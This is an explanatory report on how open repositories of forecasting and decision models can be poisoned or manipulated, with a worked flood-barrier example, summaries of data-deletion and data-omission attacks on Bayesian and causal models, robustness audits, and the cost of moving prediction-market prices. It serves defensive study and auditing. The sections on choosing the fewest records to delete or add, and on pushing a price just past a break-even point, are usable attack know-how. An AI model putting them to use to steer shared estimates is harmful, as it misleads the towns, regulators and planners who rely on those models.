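# Manipulation and Poisoning of Open Repositories of World and Decision Models

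## What open repositories of decision models are and who uses them

An open repository of decision models is a public store of models that describe how some part of the world works, from hospital admissions to crop yields, and what to do about it. Many people, organisations and AI agents contribute models, and others act on them. Because almost anyone can contribute, someone with something to gain can try to corrupt the repository, for instance by altering a model, its data or its description. Security researchers call this poisoning. It is one kind of manipulation, as are attempts to move prices, votes and ratings.

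### World models and decision models

A world model predicts how some part of the world will behave. A decision model combines a world model with a set of options and a statement of what matters, and uses them to recommend an action.

Take a town that can pay 2.0 million for a flood barrier. Its world model has three numbers in it: a 12% probability of a serious flood over the planning period, a loss of 20 million if the flood comes, and a barrier that prevents 90% of that loss. The expected saving is

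0.12 × 20 million × 0.9 = 2.16 million.

The saving exceeds the price by 0.16 million, so a decision model that counts only money recommends building. The decision margin is this gap between the recommended action and the next best one. An input's break-even point is the value at which the recommendation would change. A second town could accept all three numbers and still decide differently, because it has a hospital on the flood plain and counts lives as well as money. The two towns would then have the same world model but different decision models.

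People wrote this model by hand and named each number in it, so a sceptical councillor can point at the 12% and ask where it came from. Other world models are learned from data. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) defines these as learned internal simulators of an environment's dynamics, and places them in robotics, autonomous vehicles and AI agents. A learned flood simulator would train on decades of rainfall and river-gauge records, then generate possible futures hour by hour. The town would get its 12% from the share of simulated futures in which the streets flooded. No single parameter in the simulator represents the flood probability, so the councillor could not trace the 12% to one number and question it.

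Learned simulators also start each prediction from the last one, so a small error can grow. How much it grows depends on the design. When Parmar attacked several small simulators, the amplification factor was 2.26 in one and 0.65 in a simplified stand-in for another.

### What exists in late 2026

Squiggle Hub is the closest thing today to a public repository of written decision models. It hosts models in Squiggle, a small programming language in which a quantity can be a probability distribution. The flood model would take a few lines, with a range instead of the single figure of 12%. The core users are researchers and grantmakers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to direct giving. They use the models to compare the cost-effectiveness of charities and research programmes.

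One Squiggle model can import another. The developers imagined one person publishing estimates of the value of different research fields and a second person importing them into a model that ranks donations. The ranking would then change whenever the first person revised the estimates. The opening proposal in *Simple file import system*, a public discussion of the feature, raised the case where model A imports B and B imports C. *Introducing Squiggle AI* describes an AI tool on the Hub that turns a short prompt into a model of 100 to 200 lines. A full run cost 10 to 35 US cents at launch.

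The Hub's maker, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), stopped developing new software in 2026. In its announcement, *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, the institute promises hosting and security updates and says it has committed funding for at least four years of basic upkeep. The Hub still works, but QURI has no full-time employees and its remaining contractors review outside contributions as time allows, so hardly anyone has the job of checking what appears on the site.

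Forecast hubs have more official standing. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs hubs for influenza, COVID-19 and the respiratory virus RSV, to which outside teams send predictions every week. The influenza hub, FluSight, dates from 2013. In the first week of December 2026, 43 groups contributed 53 forecasts to it, according to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026). The groups included university laboratories, California's public health department, Google and a few individuals working alone. The RSV hub is smaller, with 14 hospital forecasts from 12 groups in mid-November, according to CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026). The CDC combines the eligible entries into one forecast, called an ensemble. The early-December flu ensemble predicted between 14,200 and 53,300 hospital admissions nationally for the week ending 19 December.

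A team sends the hub its predictions and a description of its model, and can keep the code private. The hub supplies the output of world models but recommends nothing, so its consumers add the options and values. CDC's *Behind the Model* says the forecasts are for planning and preparedness by public health and healthcare systems. A hospital manager, for example, looks at the range of predictions and decides about beds and nurses. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) could review ten years of submissions because the hub keeps each forecast and hospitals later report what happened. Those hospital reports are the outcome record, the source against which forecasts and models are scored. Squiggle Hub has no comparable record for most of its entries, since nobody will observe the true value of a research field.

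BioModels, launched in 2005, holds mathematical models of biological systems, many of them relevant to drug development. UF Health, the University of Florida's medical centre, says it saves biologists from starting from scratch with every new study. Its front page lists 1,096 manually curated models, 1,666 non-curated ones and 833 automatically generated ones. Curators try to reproduce the simulation figures in the paper that introduced a model. This catches mistyped equations but doesn't establish that the paper was right. Fewer than a third of the entries have been checked this way.

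The repository also recently moved to the University of Florida after nearly two decades at EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute near Cambridge. EMBL-EBI's *BioModels data resource moves to the University of Florida* presents the move as a way to make the repository sustainable. Sheriff (2026), in *BioModels Update*, warned software developers to point their tools at a new web address because the old connections might fail after 1 March. The warning shows that some of the repository's users are programs that fetch models automatically, without a person reading the page first.

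The newest kind of store is the agent-skill registry. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an AI agent loads to gain an ability, and at least one registry, ClawHub, already lists a package called "World Model". The security audit on the package's page found no theft or destructive behaviour, but it did find an incomplete scaffold for decision support that asks the agent to keep broad records of its user's identity, goals and business context. The package also loads a file called world_model.py and runs the first component it finds there, without checking that it is the right one. All 66 antivirus products that scanned the package found it clean, but antivirus software looks for malicious code and would also pass a package that forecast floods badly. An agent that installs such a package therefore risks both running harmful code and relying on wrong predictions.

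### The Gaia Network, a proposal for connecting models

The Gaia Network is a proposal to join models into one system that agents can query, which none of these repositories does. Its designers compare it to the World Wide Web, with causal models in place of pages, and they want rival models of the same subject to coexist and compete.

The primer *Gaia Network* explains the mechanism with the example of a plant geneticist testing a new maize strain. The geneticist labels each parameter in the model, such as average yield or drought tolerance, with an entry from a shared dictionary. The software then finds every published study that estimates the same parameter, pools their results into a kind of weighted average and returns it as the starting assumption for the new analysis. When the geneticist publishes, the new estimates are added to the pool. Other maize studies then draw on them, as do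 higher-level models that use maize yield as an input, such as a forecast of global food security.

A single study can shift a pooled estimate more when fewer other studies cover the same parameter. If four studies report a 10% yield gain and a fifth reports 20%, the plain average is 12%. With ninety-nine studies at 10% instead of four, the average would be only 10.1%. Much of what a town or a farm needs to know is local, and few people will have studied it.

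Most of the demand would come from what the designers call decision engines. In one example, a farm manager with 30,000 hectares in the American Midwest uses software that simulates combinations of seeds and farming practices, drawing on experiments and the results of other farms. In another, a food company queries its suppliers' models to choose investments that reduce the risk of shortages. Some engines could themselves become models on the network, which would then hold decision models as well as world models.

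In this design, contributors share estimates but keep the underlying data private, so a consumer who doubts an estimate cannot check the data. Each participant also chooses how much weight to give every study. The simplest method is to copy the credit that others have given it, while more elaborate methods try to infer fraud from the pattern of who trusts whom, or from credentials and outside verification. The designers expect such a network to purge itself of bad models over time, but nobody has yet built the mechanisms this would require. When a reader of *Gaia Network* asked about bad actors, the reply was that methods for detecting collusion and modelling trust remained undeveloped and were "still a research bet".

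In the first half of 2023 Digital Gaia, the company behind the design, built a prototype called Fangorn and tried it in a small pilot with partners including Savimbo, which manages community-led farming and conservation projects in Colombia. Each node in Fangorn represented one piece of land. It selected a suitable model and data, estimated the state of the land, predicted how the land would change and, where the model allowed, recommended actions. It then passed its estimates to other nodes. A language model helped turn expert knowledge and field reports into the code of the underlying model.

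The prototype assessed each project's environmental performance for investors, donors and buyers of carbon credits. Its inputs included public satellite data and data that the projects reported about themselves. Projects had a reason to distort that data, because a good assessment could bring them money. The prototype had no trust model. Its developers considered one unnecessary in a small controlled trial and relevant only at scale. That is reasonable, but it means that the pilot tested whether the idea is useful but not whether it could resist attack. Digital Gaia says that users asked for a production version and that a lack of funding prevented one.

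A separate research group, the Gaia Lab, has the similar aim of creating a safe network through which world models communicate. Its July 2025 entry in a German research directory, ErUM-Data-Hub's *Gaia Lab*, mentions no tie to the Gaia Network.

### From contributor to action

In all these systems, a model passes from a contributor to a repository, then to a consumer, and finally informs an action. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub* documents the first step unusually well. A person must review every new model's registration and every later change to its description. Once a model is registered, its weekly forecasts can enter automatically if the file passes format checks and comes from an account on the model's list of authorised submitters. This is sensible for a weekly service, but it makes an established team's account worth stealing, because forecasts submitted from it can enter without human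 review.

ACCIDDA, a disease-modelling centre that contributes to FluSight, also publishes a situation report that reprints the ensembles from all three hubs, so the report's readers may never visit a hub.

In the town's case, a hydrologist publishes the flood probability for a stretch of river, and an engineer imports it into a model of flood barriers. The town's planning software, or an AI agent working for the council, fetches the engineer's model and adds local prices. The council then votes using the result. By this point the council is three steps away from the hydrologist's estimate, and its members may not know that a particular person produced it.

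One corrupted entry can reach many consumers because they all import it from the same place. If forty towns along similar rivers each estimate their own flood risk, some will guess high and others low, and a strange figure will stand out from the neighbours' figures. But if all forty import the same entry, one altered number pushes every town's decision in the same direction, and the towns can't find the error by comparing figures because the figures all match. Automatic imports increase the risk because towns receive the change without choosing to accept it. Pooling several models can dilute a bad entry, though how well depends on how the repository combines them.

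### Poisoning, manipulation and honest error

Poisoning means corrupting a model's data, parameters, structure or description so that its users reach wrong conclusions. Someone might lower the hydrologist's 12%, falsify the river-gauge records behind it, or edit only the model's description so that towns on a different river start using it. Manipulation is broader and covers any deliberate act meant to move a shared estimate or recommendation away from what the evidence supports. For example, a building contractor who wants the barrier approved could leave the town's model unaltered and trade in a prediction market whose flood price the model takes as an input. Contracts in such a market pay out if an event happens, and people read the price as a probability, so the contractor would trade to push the flood price up.

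Honest mistakes are far more common than deliberate manipulation. QURI found that even skilled experts often made mistakes in their Squiggle models, and researchers who ran BioModels entries through five simulation engines corrected and improved more than 450 of the files that tell software how to run them. Accidentally changing 12% to 10% does as much harm as changing the same figure maliciously. But mistakes can occur more or less anywhere in a model, and many don't affect any decision. An adversary looks for the number that matters most and the reviewer least likely to notice, and tries again after a correction. A repository that handles mistakes well may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks.

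An attacker can also pose as many contributors by secretly running many accounts, known as Sybil identities. An AI tool can write a plausible model for a few cents, so each account can easily be given some work to show. Repositories have two basic defences, provenance and reputation. Provenance is a checkable record of who made a model, what they made it from, and how it has changed. The COVID-19 hub's list of authorised accounts partly covers who made a model, but not what it was made from. Reputation is a score, based on past behaviour, that sets how much a contributor's work counts. It makes new false accounts less useful, but it also gives attackers more reason to take over old, trusted ones.

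No large repository of decision models has a long record of attacks, so most of the evidence about how attackers behave and which defences work comes from similar systems. Prediction markets show when people will spend money to move a public probability, but traders can profit from correcting a false price, which a repository's users usually cannot do. Editors of Wikipedia and open maps have years of experience with hostile edits, but readers can often spot an absurd sentence, whereas a flood probability of 10% looks as plausible as one of 12%. Laboratory work on machine learning measures how much damage a given amount of bad data does, but generally assumes the attacker already has access. Experiments on AI agents in 2026 come closest to the problem a repository's users face, but there are still few of them.

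## Working out what an attacker can change and how little is enough

An attacker who wants the town to go without its flood barrier could change the 12% or other parts of the model. A defender needs to know what these parts are, who has access to each one, and how small a change would be enough, which for the flood model is one percentage point.

### Where an attacker can get in

A shared model has at least nine parts that someone could corrupt.

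| Part | What corruption could look like in the flood example | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The model loses the link between upstream building and flood risk | The author, an editor, or a data supplier if software learns the structure |
| Parameters | 12% becomes 11% | The author, anyone who takes over the author's account, or the author of an imported model |
| Stated values | The hospital's patients count for less | Whoever writes the decision model or adapts it for a town |
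| Data | Gauge readings go missing, or invented ones appear | Gauge operators, survey contractors, anyone who may submit records |
| Description | The page for a drier river's estimate claims to cover this river too | Anyone who may edit the page |
| Code | A line applies the barrier's 90% reduction twice, which cuts the expected saving to 1.94 million | Maintainers of the model and of every software library it loads |
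| Outcome record | A serious flood goes down as a minor one | The agency or local official who reports floods |
| Ratings | Fake accounts praise a worse model | Anyone who can open accounts |
| Distributed copy | The repository holds 12% but a mirror site serves 11% | Whoever runs the mirror or holds a stolen upload password |

Most of these have counterparts in computer security. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists six capabilities that an attacker of a machine-learning system might have, including control of the training data, the model's parameters and the source code. It leaves attacks on the platform that hosts a model to ordinary cybersecurity. In that field, SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of a framework for securing software, covers threats to a program on its way from author to users. In one of its cases, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file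 to the storage from which users of Codecov, a software-testing service, downloaded directly. In another, a researcher ran mirrors of several popular package registries and could have served malicious packages from them. In both cases, users could receive malicious files even if the author's original was sound.

None of NIST's six attacker capabilities covers stated values, which may be the hardest part to police. A scoring system can eventually test a flood probability against enough floods, but floods can't show whether a town gave its hospital patients the wrong weight. An attacker's change to that weight will be caught only if someone reads the values and objects.

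If software learns a model's structure from data, an attacker can corrupt that structure without editing the model. NOTEARS is an algorithm that infers a graph of what causes what from a table of measurements. *Tearing Apart NOTEARS* (2022) describes how an attacker can reverse a chain of causes in that graph by rescaling the variables. This works because the direction of the arrows depends on the variances of the variables. Recording rainfall in millimetres instead of metres, for example, multiplies its variance by a million, although the rainfall itself is the same. Rescaling cannot replace one common cause with another, because that would require changing how the variables depend on each other.

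### Steering, degrading and discrediting

Which defences have a chance depends on what the attacker wants.

An attacker who wants to steer one decision needs the model to stay accurate everywhere else, because its good record is why the town relies on it. A road contractor who wants the town to spend its 2.0 million on resurfacing would shift the flood probability for this one river and leave the probabilities for a hundred others unchanged, so the model's average score would barely move.

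An attacker who wants to degrade every decision, perhaps a rival service or a hostile government, would plant large errors in many places until nobody could plan with the repository. Scores would fall throughout, so the operators would soon notice, but they would then have a lot to repair. NIST similarly distinguishes an integrity violation, which makes a system produce the predictions the attacker wants, from an availability breakdown, which stops other people from getting reliable service.

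An attacker can discredit a sound model without changing it, so this kind of attack fits neither category well. A landowner who dislikes a flood model's estimate could open twenty accounts to report the model as broken, or put an obvious mistake into a copy and publicise the mistake. If the repository automatically suspends any model under complaint, the false reports would be enough to get the model suspended.

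Steering gets most of the attention below, because it needs the smallest change and leaves the least evidence.

### One percentage point

The barrier would prevent 90% of a 20 million loss, or 18 million. Building therefore pays when 18 million times the flood probability exceeds the price of 2.0 million, and the break-even probability is

2.0 / 18 = 11.1%.

An attacker who changes one digit to make the figure 11% lowers the expected saving from 2.16 million to 1.98 million, which is enough for the model to recommend against building.

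The other inputs are about as close to their break-even points. The recommendation flips if the loss falls from 20 million to 18.5 million, if the barrier prevents 83% of the loss instead of 90%, or if the price rises to 2.16 million. An attacker could also make smaller changes to several inputs at once. Lowering the probability to 11.7%, the loss to 19.5 million and the share of the loss prevented to 87.5% changes each figure by less than 3%, but together the changes bring the saving down to 1.996 million, just under the price. A reviewer who checks each number separately and allows a few per cent either way would accept all three.

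Scoring the forecasts would not help much either. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the flood comes and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is 12%, a forecast of 12% has an expected score of 0.1056 and a forecast of 11% has an expected score of 0.1057. The false forecast raises the expected score by 0.0001, the square of the one-point error.

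A difference that small takes a very long record to detect. For an 80% chance of catching the error, with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the number of independent outcomes needed is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.115 × 0.885 / 0.01² ≈ 8,000.

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard statistical constants for those two rates, 0.115 is the midpoint between the true and false probabilities, and 0.01 is the error. Five hundred towns that flooded independently would take sixteen planning periods to produce 8,000 outcomes, and in practice it would take longer because towns on the same river flood together. By then every barrier decision would be decades old. To stop this attack, a defender has to catch the edit itself or question the evidence behind the new number.

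### What the towns lose

The same arithmetic limits the damage. A town that wrongly skips the barrier loses only its decision margin, 0.16 million in expected value. A one-point error in the probability shifts the expected saving by 0.18 million, so it can only change decisions with a margin smaller than that. To make a town with a comfortable margin choose badly, the attacker has to introduce a larger error, which is much easier to detect. A false figure of 7% would be detectable with fewer than 300 independent outcomes.

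This bound applies to a choice between two actions. With more options, the town's loss is the gap between the best option and the one the attacker gets it to adopt, which can be larger than the gap between the best and second-best options.

The ceiling also applies per town, so 500 identical towns that import the estimate would lose 80 million between them. Not building barriers would save them 1,000 million, but about 60 would flood, and each of those would suffer 18 million of damage that a barrier would have prevented, 1,080 million in all. The other towns would come out ahead and have no reason to complain. Real towns would not be identical, and the false figure would change the decision only in those whose break-even point lies between 11% and 12%. An operator who knows its consumers' break-even points can count these towns.

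The attacker's gain is unrelated to any of these sums. If the 2.0 million goes to the road contractor instead, the contractor receives more than twelve times what the town loses. Across 500 towns, the contracts would total a billion. A defender who judged the threat by one town's potential loss would badly underestimate how hard an attacker might try.

### Choosing which records to remove

Changing a published number leaves a visible edit, but an attacker who can alter the underlying data can cause the analyst to produce the wrong number in good faith. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) gives a general method for choosing which records to tamper with.

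They study Bayesian models. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it into a posterior, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. In their set-up, an observation has a weight of 1 if it stays in the dataset, 0 if the attacker deletes it, and 2 if the attacker adds a second copy. In the honest analysis, all the weights are 1.

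Let h be the quantity the attacker cares about, such as the flood probability. The effect of observation i on the posterior average of h is

∂E[h(θ)] / ∂wᵢ = Cov(h(θ), log p(xᵢ | θ)),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, wᵢ is the weight and p(xᵢ | θ) is the probability that a given setting of the parameters assigns to the observation. To compute it, the analyst draws many plausible parameter settings from the posterior. If the settings with a high flood probability are also the ones that explain observation i best, the covariance is positive and the observation is holding the estimate up. Deleting it lowers the estimate by roughly the covariance, and duplicating it raises the estimate by about as much.

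For a plain average, as in the maize example from the Gaia Network, the covariance reduces to the study's result minus the average, divided by the number of studies. With four studies at 10% and one at 20%, the average is 12% and the formula gives the odd study an effect of (20 − 12) / 5 = 1.6 points. Deleting that study actually moves the average by 2 points, from 12% to 10%. With ninety-nine studies at 10% and one at 20%, the formula gives 0.099 points and the true change is 0.1. The formula is therefore very accurate when there are many studies but understates the effect when there are few, which is when a single record matters most.

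An attacker who wants to change a decision can use the utility gap as h. The gap is the value of the action the model now recommends minus the value of the one the attacker prefers, and its posterior average is the decision margin. For the barrier, the gap is 18 million × p − 2.0 million, where p is the flood probability. The attacker looks for the fewest changes that push the average below zero. If the preferred action has several rivals, there is one gap for each, and all of their averages must fall below zero. The attacker doesn't need to specify the rest of the posterior.

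### Seven homes out of 919

Naveiro and colleagues tried this on a survey of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, covering 919 homes in the 85 counties of Minnesota. An imagined regulator must decide whether to order remedial work on a new home in Lake County. The work costs 2,000. The regulator values the health damage at 700 for each picocurie of radon per litre of air, up to a cap of 50,000. With the full data, the expected health damage is about 2,188, which is 188 more than the work costs, so the regulator orders the work.

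The attacker, perhaps the developer of the house, can only delete homes, and cannot delete any from Lake County. Seven deletions were enough to change the recommendation to doing nothing, because they lowered the expected health cost to about 1,976. Six deletions brought the gap between the options to zero without reversing it.

The seven homes were in five other counties. Deleting them could affect Lake County because the model treats counties as similar and uses readings from each to help estimate the rest. Statisticians build models this way because many counties have few readings of their own. The deletions lowered the model's prediction for a typical Lake County home, which accounts for about 173 of the drop in cost. They also made homes look more alike than they are, which made very high readings seem less likely and lowered the cost by about another 46. Two of the deleted homes, in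 Carver County, had low radon levels, so someone checking for missing high readings would not have thought to look for them.

A town could therefore verify all its own flood records and still get a corrupted answer if its model also uses data from other towns. The proposed Gaia Network would pool data this way on a large scale.

A second experiment targeted a scientific finding. Among 152 soil samples from the banks of the Meuse, those from frequently flooded sites contain more zinc. The estimated effect is 0.42 on a standardised scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.18 to 0.66 (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under the model). A regulator might cite that finding to restrict building on the flood plain. Deleting 20 sites, 13% of the data, cut the estimate to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. When the researchers instead deleted the 20 sites that most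 plainly supported the finding, the interval stayed above zero. Only eight sites were in both sets, so a curator who protected just the most conspicuous evidence would have left 12 of the first attack's 20 targets unprotected.

In these demonstrations on public datasets, the researchers acted as both attacker and defender. They picked Lake County because its margin was thin, and they set the costs themselves. The experiments show that such decisions exist, but not how common they are. The barrier's margin is 8% of its price and Lake County's was about 9% of the cost of the work, so the flood decision is at least in the same range.

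In a further experiment with 200 simulated observations, the researchers raised the variance of one estimate from 0.014 to more than 0.2 while keeping its average close to the original. An attacker could discredit a model this way, because users would see nearly the same answer with far less confidence in it and might reasonably stop using the model. The attack was allowed many changes to the data, up to 100 deletions and duplications.

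### What the attacker has to know, and has to reach

The attacker in all these experiments knows the data, the prior, the formula that connects parameters to observations and, when the target is a decision, the victim's values. NIST calls this white-box knowledge and considers it a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. In an open repository, this knowledge is close to normal, because contributors publish this information so that others can check it. The Gaia Network's plan to keep raw data private would make the attacker's calculation harder, but it would also prevent consumers from running the same calculation as a check.

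The stronger assumption Naveiro and colleagues make is that the attacker can intercept the whole dataset and remove other people's records before the analyst sees it. A data supplier can do this, as can whoever decides which readings to discard as faulty, but an ordinary contributor to a repository can't.

Earlier work suggests the attacker can get by with somewhat less knowledge. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, used the same weights but had the attacker specify a complete target posterior. This takes more planning but lets the attacker keep other estimates unchanged so that nothing else looks odd. On 404 records of Boston house prices, changing about 7% of the data cut the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8 and left the effect of a house's age almost untouched. The attack picked similar records when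 repeated with a different prior, so an attacker with plenty of data could guess the prior and do nearly as well.

The most striking case is a trial of small loans to 16,560 businesses in Mexico. Analysis of the unaltered data put the effect on profits at −4.71, with an interval that just included zero. After 20 deletions and duplications, 0.12% of the data, the estimate was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker would have gone from no evidence of a benefit to apparent evidence of a large one. Unlike the attack on house prices, this one also changed the model's estimate of how much profits vary, which a careful reviewer might have noticed.

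Carreau and colleagues point out that removing duplicates, a seemingly easy defence, would also discard the genuine duplicates that real datasets contain, and that an attacker can switch to deletions alone, which are far harder to detect.

### When every record is genuine

If a repository requires sensors to sign their readings cryptographically, so that nobody can alter or invent one, a supplier can still hold readings back. *Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can only withhold data and wants software to learn a causal graph with one link missing. In the flood model, this could be the link between building upstream and flooding downstream.

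The attack exploits an assumption made by most software for incomplete data, that whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. This holds when, for example, a gauge's battery runs flat on an ordinary day. The attacker breaks the assumption by choosing which values to hide so that the remaining data look like a sample from a world without the link.

In a simulation with three variables, the attack removed the target link every time against every learning method tested, while hiding the same amount of data at random never removed it. On a real biological dataset with 853 samples and 11 variables, the attack succeeded in 70% to 95% of runs against the method it was mainly designed for, compared with 15% to 50% when data was hidden at random. Results against other methods were mixed. The attack almost always failed against one of them in a six-variable simulation. On the biological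 data, that same method lost the link even when data was hidden at random, so its losing the link under attack is only weak evidence that the attack works.

The attacker also had to hide a lot of data. The attack masked 27% of all values in the small simulation, 14% in the biological dataset, and 70% of the rows in the two targeted columns of the six-variable simulation. These are much larger shares than seven homes out of 919. A curator who knows how many readings each gauge should have produced could see gaps of that size without any statistics. Signed data therefore need to come with an expected count, and a supplier who falls well short of it should have to explain why.

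### Running the attack as an audit

A repository can find which records its recommendations depend on with the same calculation an attacker would use to choose which records to remove. Economists were using a version of this calculation before anyone presented it as an attack. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked how much of a study's data one would have to drop to change its conclusion. Testing every combination is impractical because there are over a billion ways to drop four records from 400, and reanalysing the data for each would take more than 33 years at one second apiece. Their method uses a single analysis to give each record an influence score, then adds up the scores from the largest down until the predicted change is big enough to change the conclusion.

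In the same Mexican loan trial, one record out of about 16,500 determined whether the estimated average effect on profit was positive or negative. Carreau and colleagues needed 20 changes because they wanted an interval that excluded zero, not just a change of sign. Auditors therefore have to set their threshold before they start, and for a decision model the natural threshold is the break-even point.

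Broderick and colleagues found that this fragility depends on how strong the effect is compared with the noise in the data. It does not show up in standard errors, the usual measure of a result's precision, and does not go away as the dataset grows. Some results they examined survived the removal of 5% or 10% of the records. Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, extended the method to Bayesian models that analysts fit by random sampling, a class that includes many of the models a repository would hold.

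For the flood model, an auditor would score each gauge record by its covariance with the utility gap, remove the few with the highest scores, and fit the model again, because the scores are approximate. If the recommendation flips, the auditor has proof that this many deletions are enough. If it doesn't, some other set of the same size might still flip it.

Ranking records only once, at the start, can miss such a set, because records can hide one another's influence. Several records that matter little alone can matter a great deal together. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an example with five data points in which the most influential single point is not in the most influential group of three. In the Meuse experiment, the attack that ranked records only once failed even with 40 deletions, while the best versions, which kept recalculating, came close to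 succeeding with 20. An audit based on one ranking would have rated the finding at least twice as robust as it was.

Konrad and Kuschnig also found a fast algorithm that exactly identifies the group with the most influence on a single effect in a linear regression, once the adjustments for other variables are fixed. No such algorithm is known for models in general. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) notes that several versions of the exact problem are computationally intractable even for ordinary linear regression.

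In many repositories, outsiders can add records but not remove them, so deletion is also the wrong test there. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (Kim, 2026) presents an audit for that case. The auditor lists the false records that would plausibly pass validation, limits how many could come from one contributor, one site and the whole network, and calculates the fewest additions that would move the estimate past a chosen threshold. In a worked example with two sites, the limits were two records per contributor, three per site and five overall. The true effect was positive, but two added records made the estimate negative when the fitted model was held fixed, and four did so after a complete reanalysis. The quicker fixed-model calculation therefore overestimated the vulnerability, which is the safer error for an audit, but it isn't guaranteed to err in that direction every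 time.

The flood probability shows what such an audit might report. Suppose the 12% is a plain average of five published estimates that all say 12%, and that a false estimate of 8% would pass review. Two false estimates would lower the average to 10.9%, below the break-even point. With twenty-five genuine estimates, the attacker would need eight false ones. If each contributor could submit only one estimate, the attacker would need eight accounts, which is a real obstacle only if accounts are hard to fake.

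Publishing these results in an open repository tells an attacker little, because an attacker with the same data can run the same calculations. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) observes that influence methods measure how much a result changes but offer little guidance on how to interpret the change. Kim distinguishes this kind of audit, which measures how exposed an estimate is, from a forensic test of whether anyone has tampered with it. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep fragile results but treat them as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations. If two false estimates could reverse the barrier decision, a repository's operators can also use the list to identify the few sources to check before a town decides whether to spend 2.0 million.

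## Estimating whether manipulation pays: evidence from prediction markets

A small change can reverse the barrier decision, but a defender also needs to know whether anyone would bother to make it. That depends on how much the change would cost the attacker and how much it would earn. Almost no records of either exist for repositories. They do exist for prediction markets, where moving a price requires a trade for a recorded sum of money.

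### How a price becomes a shared estimate

In a market on the town's flood, a "yes" share pays 1 if the flood comes and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 15% will buy at 0.12, expecting to make 0.03 a share, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% will buy "no" shares, which pay 1 if the flood doesn't come, and this pushes the "yes" price down. The price settles where the two sides balance, so it reflects the opinions of everyone who trades, weighted roughly by how much money each is willing to risk.

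People outside a prediction market use its price as a probability. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) point out in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that for many questions, such as how a particular war will go, a market is the only public source of a probability. A newspaper prints the price or a planner enters it in a spreadsheet, usually without knowing who traded. This reliance gives people a reason to distort the price. Politicians used to bet on themselves to look more likely to win, and a flood-barrier builder might similarly bet on a flood to win a contract.

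### What it costs to move a price

Manifold, a site where users create their own markets, sets prices with a formula instead of matching buyers with sellers. Rasooly and Rozzi describe the simplest version of this formula, the constant-product rule. An automated market maker holds y yes shares and n no shares, and the price of yes is n / (n + y). If it holds 1,000 of each, the price of yes is 50%.

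Suppose a manipulator pays x units for yes shares. The market maker turns the money into x new yes shares and x new no shares and adds both to its reserves. It then hands over q yes shares, just enough to bring the product of the two reserves back to its old value:

(1,000 + x − q) × (1,000 + x) = 1,000 × 1,000.

At a price of 55%, the reserves hold about 1,105.5 no shares and 904.5 yes shares. To move the price there, the manipulator pays 105.5 units for 201 shares, an average of 0.525 per share.

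The manipulator can expect to recover most of that money. If the true chance is 50%, the 201 shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so the expected loss is about 5. If nobody trades against the manipulator, they can avoid even that loss by selling the shares back, which returns the price to 50% and recovers the whole stake, minus any fee.

The manipulator's loss is also the most that other traders can earn by correcting the price. Someone who knows that the true chance is 50% can buy "No" shares until the price returns to 50%, for an expected profit of 5 units. If several traders correct the price, they share the 5 units and have to cover the cost of finding out that 55% was wrong.

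The table gives the cost of some other pushes, assuming the starting price is right and the two reserves multiply to a million, as above.

| Push | Money tied up | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 105.5 | 5.0 |
| 50% to 60% | 224.7 | 20.6 |
| 50% to 90% | 2,000 | 667 |
| 12% to 11% | 136.4 | 0.8 |

Doubling a small push roughly quadruples the manipulator's expected loss, so small pushes cost the least for their size and give other traders the least reward for correcting them. In the last row, the case that matters to the town, a road contractor who wants the flood price just below the barrier's break-even point of 11.1% would expect to lose 0.8 units, which is too little for anyone to study the river and correct the price.

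Correcting the price is even less attractive when the market takes years to close. Moving the price back from 11% to 12% would tie up about 18 units of a trader's money. If the market ran for ten years and money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, holding the shares to the end would cost 8.5 units in lost interest, ten times the expected profit. The manipulator would lose more interest, about 65 units, but the road contract would cover that loss.

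All these figures grow in proportion to the reserves. If the contractor would make a profit of 200,000 on the 2.0 million road job, the reserves would have to be about 250,000 times larger for the expected loss on one push to match that profit. Other traders could increase the loss by trading the price back, since the contractor would have to push it again each time.

### The case that markets correct themselves

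Economists have argued for twenty years that other traders will trade against a manipulator, and that manipulators may even improve a market. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, modelled a market in which one trader wants the price near a private target. If the other traders don't know the target, they expect a push toward its average value and allow for it, so that average has no effect on the price. They can't predict how far this manipulator's target lies from the average. Trades caused by that difference are unrelated to the truth, so informed traders can profit from them. A more unpredictable manipulator therefore makes information more valuable to traders, and prices can become more accurate on average.

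Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* clarifies that this argument is about the average over all the occasions when a manipulator might turn up, because the prospect of easy profits attracts people who research the question. When a manipulator does buy, the purchase still raises the price. Hanson adds that the argument is no absolute guarantee, because the other traders have to know that manipulation is likely, and somebody has to be able to find out the truth for less than the profit on offer. A town deciding on a single barrier also sees only one price, which may differ from the average.

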